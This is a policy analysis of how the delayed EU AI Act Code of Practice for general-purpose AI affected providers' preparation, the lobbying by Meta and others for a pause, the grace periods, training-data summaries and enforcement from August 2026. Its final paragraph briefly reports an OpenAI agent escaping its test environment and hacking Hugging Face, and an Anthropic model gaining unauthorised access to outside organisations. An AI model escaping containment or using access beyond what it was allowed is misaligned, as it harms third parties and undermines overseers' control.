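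The campaign won no postponement for GPAI models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, updated in October 2026, still lists 2 August 2025 as the date the GPAI chapter began to apply. Legislators said they delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities and the system for checking products. Neither problem mattered much to GPAI providers, who depended on the Code and the AI Office instead.

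Timing probably helped too. By November 2025 the GPAI duties already applied, as the Commission noted in its proposal. Postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were supposed to be following, which is harder to justify than moving a future date. The Commission's refusal in July therefore made its position easier to defend in November. Apart from some leniency for signatories, the refusal held for GPAI models, but for high-risk systems it lasted less than five months.

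### Did reopening the Act weaken it?

The opponents' warning was partly right. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent explainer, concludes that "nothing already in force was rolled back", which is true of the dates but not of every duty. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. Legislators softened this to requiring measures that support such understanding. They also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so that a function which merely adds convenience or efficiency to a product does not by itself make the AI high-risk.

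But they also tightened the law. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators also clarified when the AI Office supervises AI systems built on the provider's own model. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those used in law enforcement, border management and financial institutions (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). This clarification affects GPAI providers directly but does not give them more time.

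People who wanted a lighter law were also dissatisfied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act overregulates and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. Brussels will need that time, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Parliament had pressed for fixed dates in its negotiating position, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Fixed dates avoid the weakness in Standerski's idea of waiting for the tools, because slow work on standards will not by itself move the deadline again. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will face another request for delay.

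### Meta's request for a longer pause

*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, the 2026 paper that called for a pause until at least August 2028, came from Meta. Its two pages don't name a company, but the German lobby register lists them under Facebook Germany GmbH, which also represents its affiliated companies. According to the register entry (Lobbyregister, *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung*, 2025), the company sent the paper to Germany's digital ministry on 26 March 2026. Parliament adopted its negotiating position the same day, and talks with the governments were about to begin.

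Meta objected to limiting the delay to high-risk systems. It wanted one application date for the whole framework, including the GPAI rules and the transparency rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content. It also wanted the AI Office to have a legal mandate to enforce the Act "in the spirit of innovation". By then the GPAI duties had applied for almost eight months, so the "pause" would have suspended them and removed the first two years in which the Commission could impose fines.

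The Code's lateness was not Meta's main grievance. When Meta refused to sign the finished Code in July 2025, its policy chief Joel Kaplan complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*. He also cited the chief executives' letter in support. Facebook Germany had registered its demand for a pause on 26 June 2025, before the Code was published, and the first paper in that entry went to the digital ministry on 19 May (Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025)). In September, after the final text was out, it registered a further request to revise the Code and the Commission's GPAI guidelines (Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025)).

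One company's filings show that publishing the Code on time would not have satisfied every developer that asked for a pause. Facebook Germany's entry in the Lobbyregister (2026) still listed the demand on 31 August 2026, four weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine GPAI providers. The filings do not show why the other campaigners wanted a pause, and many of them cared mostly about high-risk systems.

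## What the delay did to providers' preparation

If the Commission had met its deadline, providers would have had 92 days to study the Code before their duties began on 2 August 2025. The delay cut that to 23 days, a loss of three quarters. But the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026, and the delay shortened the time between the Code's publication and that date by about 15 percent, from 457 days to 388.

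Providers were also waiting for the Commission's guidelines and its template for the training-data summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July and the template to 24 July.

| Document | Date in 2025 | Days until the duties applied | Days until enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, as the Act required | 2 May | 92 | 457 |
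| Code, as published | 10 July | 23 | 388 |
| Guidelines | 18 July | 15 | 380 |
| Template | 24 July | 9 | 374 |
| Assessment of the Code as adequate | 1 August | 1 | 366 |

Some companies needed the guidelines to find out whether they had any duties. According to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice*, a summary on AI-Regulation.com, the guidelines cover models that can generate text, audio, images or video and were trained with more than 10²³ operations. They also treat a company as a provider if it substantially modifies someone else's model and releases the result, and companies in that position had 15 days' notice.

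The template is a six-page form that providers use to describe the model, the sources of its training data, and how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. In mid-July, providers didn't know whether they would have it in time. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi said in an interview with Jahangir that officials had hinted it might come after 2 August (*How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, 2025).

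### An old model and a new one

How much the delay mattered depended on when a model came out. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's o3, for example, was on the market by spring 2025, so OpenAI had 753 days from the Code's publication to prepare, instead of the 822 it would have had without the delay. Losing 8 percent of that time is unlikely to have harmed its preparation.

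If a provider updated an old model in the autumn of 2025 and the change was large enough, the result could count as a new model with immediate duties. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that it was unclear how large the change had to be, and that the guidelines would have to settle this. Until the guidelines were published on 18 July, a provider could not be sure which of the two deadlines applied to its next release.

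A company releasing a new model on 15 August 2025 was in a much worse position. It would have had 105 days to prepare if the Code had been published on time. Instead, it had 36 days from the Code's publication, 28 from the guidelines' and 22 from the template's. It needed its documentation and copyright policy in place from the first day. The training-data summary was due by the time the model went on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. If the model carried systemic risk, the company also had to notify the AI Office and meet the safety and security duties.

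The company could write documents in 36 days, but it could not have retrained the model even in 105. Developers usually collect most of a large model's training data months before release, so a promise to make crawlers obey robots.txt could only affect future models. The delay mainly reduced the time available for paperwork, internal procedures and legal advice.

The delay does not seem to have held back releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duties began. In July, Bertuzzi had predicted that product teams would launch anyway and leave the legal team to "figure it out".

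### What companies could prepare before July

Providers had a draft to work from before the final Code appeared on 10 July. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), public since March, already included a form for documenting a model, and the final Code kept a version of it. The draft also stated that companies should not expect numerical performance indicators in the final text. A provider could therefore begin collecting facts about its model in the spring with little risk of wasting the work.

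The safety part was less settled. The draft had sixteen commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final Code has ten. The chairs merged and rearranged much of the material, so the lower number does not mean six duties disappeared. But a compliance team that had assigned staff and procedures to each of the sixteen had to review those assignments.

The largest developers had another head start. Signatories with systemic-risk models must give the AI Office a "framework", a document setting out how they identify, assess and reduce severe risks. Several had already written one for their own purposes, partly because of promises made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates OpenAI's then-current version to 15 April 2025 and Anthropic's to 14 May, both before the Code. Meta's was from 14 July, xAI's from 20 August and Google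 DeepMind's from 22 September. Google's was already version 3.0, so the company also had earlier versions to build on.

Companies' existing frameworks scored low in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

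The criteria behind these scores differ from the Code's and are stricter in places, so the scores do not measure compliance with it. They also rate what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But some of the gaps concern things the Code requires. For example, signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, while Stelling and colleagues found that most companies documented no senior risk officer and seven of the twelve made no commitment to internal audit. The study came out five months after the Code, so the 69 days lost in the spring do not fully explain these gaps.

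Smaller developers and newcomers had less to build on. For them, the three months the legislators had planned would have been more valuable.

### How signatories got extra time

The Commission dealt with the shortage of time by being lenient. On 27 June, Google's representatives asked a member of Virkkunen's staff about grace periods for the Code and the guidelines, "given that they will be published only days ahead of their applicability". Kroet reported in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* that the Commission was already considering a grace period for companies that signed the Code.

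The idea of a grace period came up again at a workshop with model providers on 2 July. *AI model providers could see two-month grace period to comply* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it would last two months or more, and possibly longer for the risk rules on the most powerful models. The Commission officially denied this, and on 4 July its spokesman ruled out both a grace period and a pause. Less than a week later, when the Code came out, a source told Euronews that signatories would not have to comply fully on 2 August (Kroet, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*). According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had offered the grace period in private meetings and admitted it only after the press found out.

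The European Commission then published the offer in two versions. In a passage about the first year in its general questions and answers on the Code, it wrote that if signatories "do not fully implement all commitments immediately", the AI Office will not consider them to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission added that it would enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026.

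In separate answers on how to sign the Code, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It explained that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time, and that it had published the Code "only recently on July 10, 2025". The Commission came close to admitting that 23 days were too few, though it did not mention the missed deadline.

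With "will not", the Commission made a promise that covered the Act as well as the Code. Adding "necessarily" left the AI Office free to decide case by case, and that version promised nothing about breaches of the Act. In both versions the Commission said that the AI Office would treat these companies as acting in good faith, but a careful lawyer would have based plans on the weaker version.

This was in effect a grace period for signatories, because the duties applied but the regulator announced in advance that it would tolerate incomplete compliance. If the stronger wording is read literally, the tolerance lasted a year, more than five times as long as the delay.

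The promise also gave signatories little extra protection that year, because the Commission could not yet fine any GPAI provider. The Future of Life Institute describes the whole year as a "grace period" for everyone. The promise mainly helped signatories by making it less likely that the AI Office would use its new powers in August 2026 to punish them for gaps in 2025.

The Commission gave vaguer assurances to companies that did not sign the Code. Its guidelines describe a "collaborative, staged and proportionate" approach to providers in general, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, and encourage them to contact the AI Office early. But the Commission did not promise to presume that non-signatories were acting in good faith. It expected them to report their own measures and explain why these were enough, for instance by comparing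 them with the Code point by point. It also warned them of more requests for information and access to their models.

I think it is fair to ask why the Commission tied the relief to a signature, since non-signatories had lost the same 69 days. A company that planned to comply in its own way still needed the final Code for that comparison. The Commission used its own delay to give companies a reason to sign. Bertuzzi said the message was about a list of "good guys" and a list of "bad guys", and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join (Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

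### Who signed, and what the others objected to

The AI Office invited signatures on 17 July and asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, although companies may join or leave at any time. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were on the first list, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies in full, still including all of these large developers.

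Google signed on 30 July, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, feared "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets (Kroet, in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*). A day later, Elon Musk's xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach (Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*). xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

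Meta, which also complained of overreach, refused to sign any part of the Code. None of the three companies gave the Code's lateness as its main objection. That doesn't prove the delay was harmless to them, because by late July complaining about lost time could achieve little, while complaining about copyright might still influence how the AI Office applied the rules.

Mistral's chief executive signed the letter of 3 July that asked for a two-year pause, and by 13 July the company had announced that it would sign the Code. These positions are compatible, because a company can want a duty postponed and still take the easiest way of meeting it once the Commission has refused a pause. Signing also brought leniency. Mistral's speed suggests that it did not need three months to decide whether it could accept the text, though complying takes much longer than deciding to sign. Black Forest Labs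 also signed the letter and is on the Commission's list of signatories to the Code.

### What providers published

Most of the compliance work is confidential. Signatories send their safety frameworks and reports on individual models to the AI Office, and give technical documentation to authorities or customers. The main exception is the training-data summary, which every provider must publish for each new model. These summaries show the effect of the template's delay more than the Code's, but they are the best public evidence of how companies treated the new duties.

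No study has isolated the effect of the delay. Every provider faced the same dates, so researchers can't compare them with a group that got the documents on time. The releases of late 2025 still allow a rough check.

OpenAI had the template for 14 days before it released GPT-5, which could plausibly explain why it published only a sentence or so about the training data. Google released Gemini 3 in November, almost four months after the template, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. Both had the template for longer than the three months legislators had planned for the Code. Neither published a summary close to the template's level of detail, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). All three companies had signed the Code.

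Open Future, a think tank that favours more disclosure, suspected that providers were "effectively buying time" until enforcement, each waiting for another to go first. It also suggested that they were reluctant to reveal that they train on all the data they can get, which is much the same for each of them.

Later evidence fits the first explanation. After an exhaustive search, Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries by 12 January 2026, and in March they still had none from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Tech Policy Press). The four providers that had published were all small, open-source or both, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). An AI Office official complained that month that larger providers were hesitant to share information, while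 some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the count of published summaries was 39. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* shows that it had reached 80 by December. Companies had also released many more models by then, and the researchers may have missed some early summaries because providers often put them in obscure places. But the timing suggests that the enforcement date prompted large companies to publish. An earlier template might have helped OpenAI in August 2025, but it probably would not have changed much for Google in November.

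*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. None listed the specific websites they had crawled, though the template asks for domains. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did.

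Pleias, a small French developer, and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades. This weakens the argument that late rules hurt small companies most, at least for this duty. However, developers who build on openly licensed data have much less to hide, and small companies that gave up or stayed away would not appear in the list.

Signing the Code made no obvious difference either. Summaries from Meta, which didn't sign, got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same as most of Anthropic's. By the lab's preliminary count, 46 models from signatories and others still lacked a summary in December 2026. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released in the first week of August 2025. Their developers had the least time to prepare, but that no longer explains why the summaries were still missing sixteen months later.

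All these counts and grades come from the same research group in Dublin, which is partly funded by Mozilla and based its standards on its own reading of the law. The AI Office could be more lenient or stricter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The regulator had not been ready in 2025 either. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the AI Office had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its safety unit and still had no lead scientist. A few days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By then the Commission had set up a panel of 60 independent experts, and it appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

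The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It had also asked questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions.

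Companies must answer such requests. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply. It can also evaluate a model itself or order specific measures, and as a last resort fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual turnover. On 11 September, its spokesman Regnier said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

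He was responding to a series of security incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had signed the full Code, but the first-year leniency for signatories did not protect them from questions once it ended. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, but their dispute is about the law's meaning rather than the timing of the Commission's guidance.
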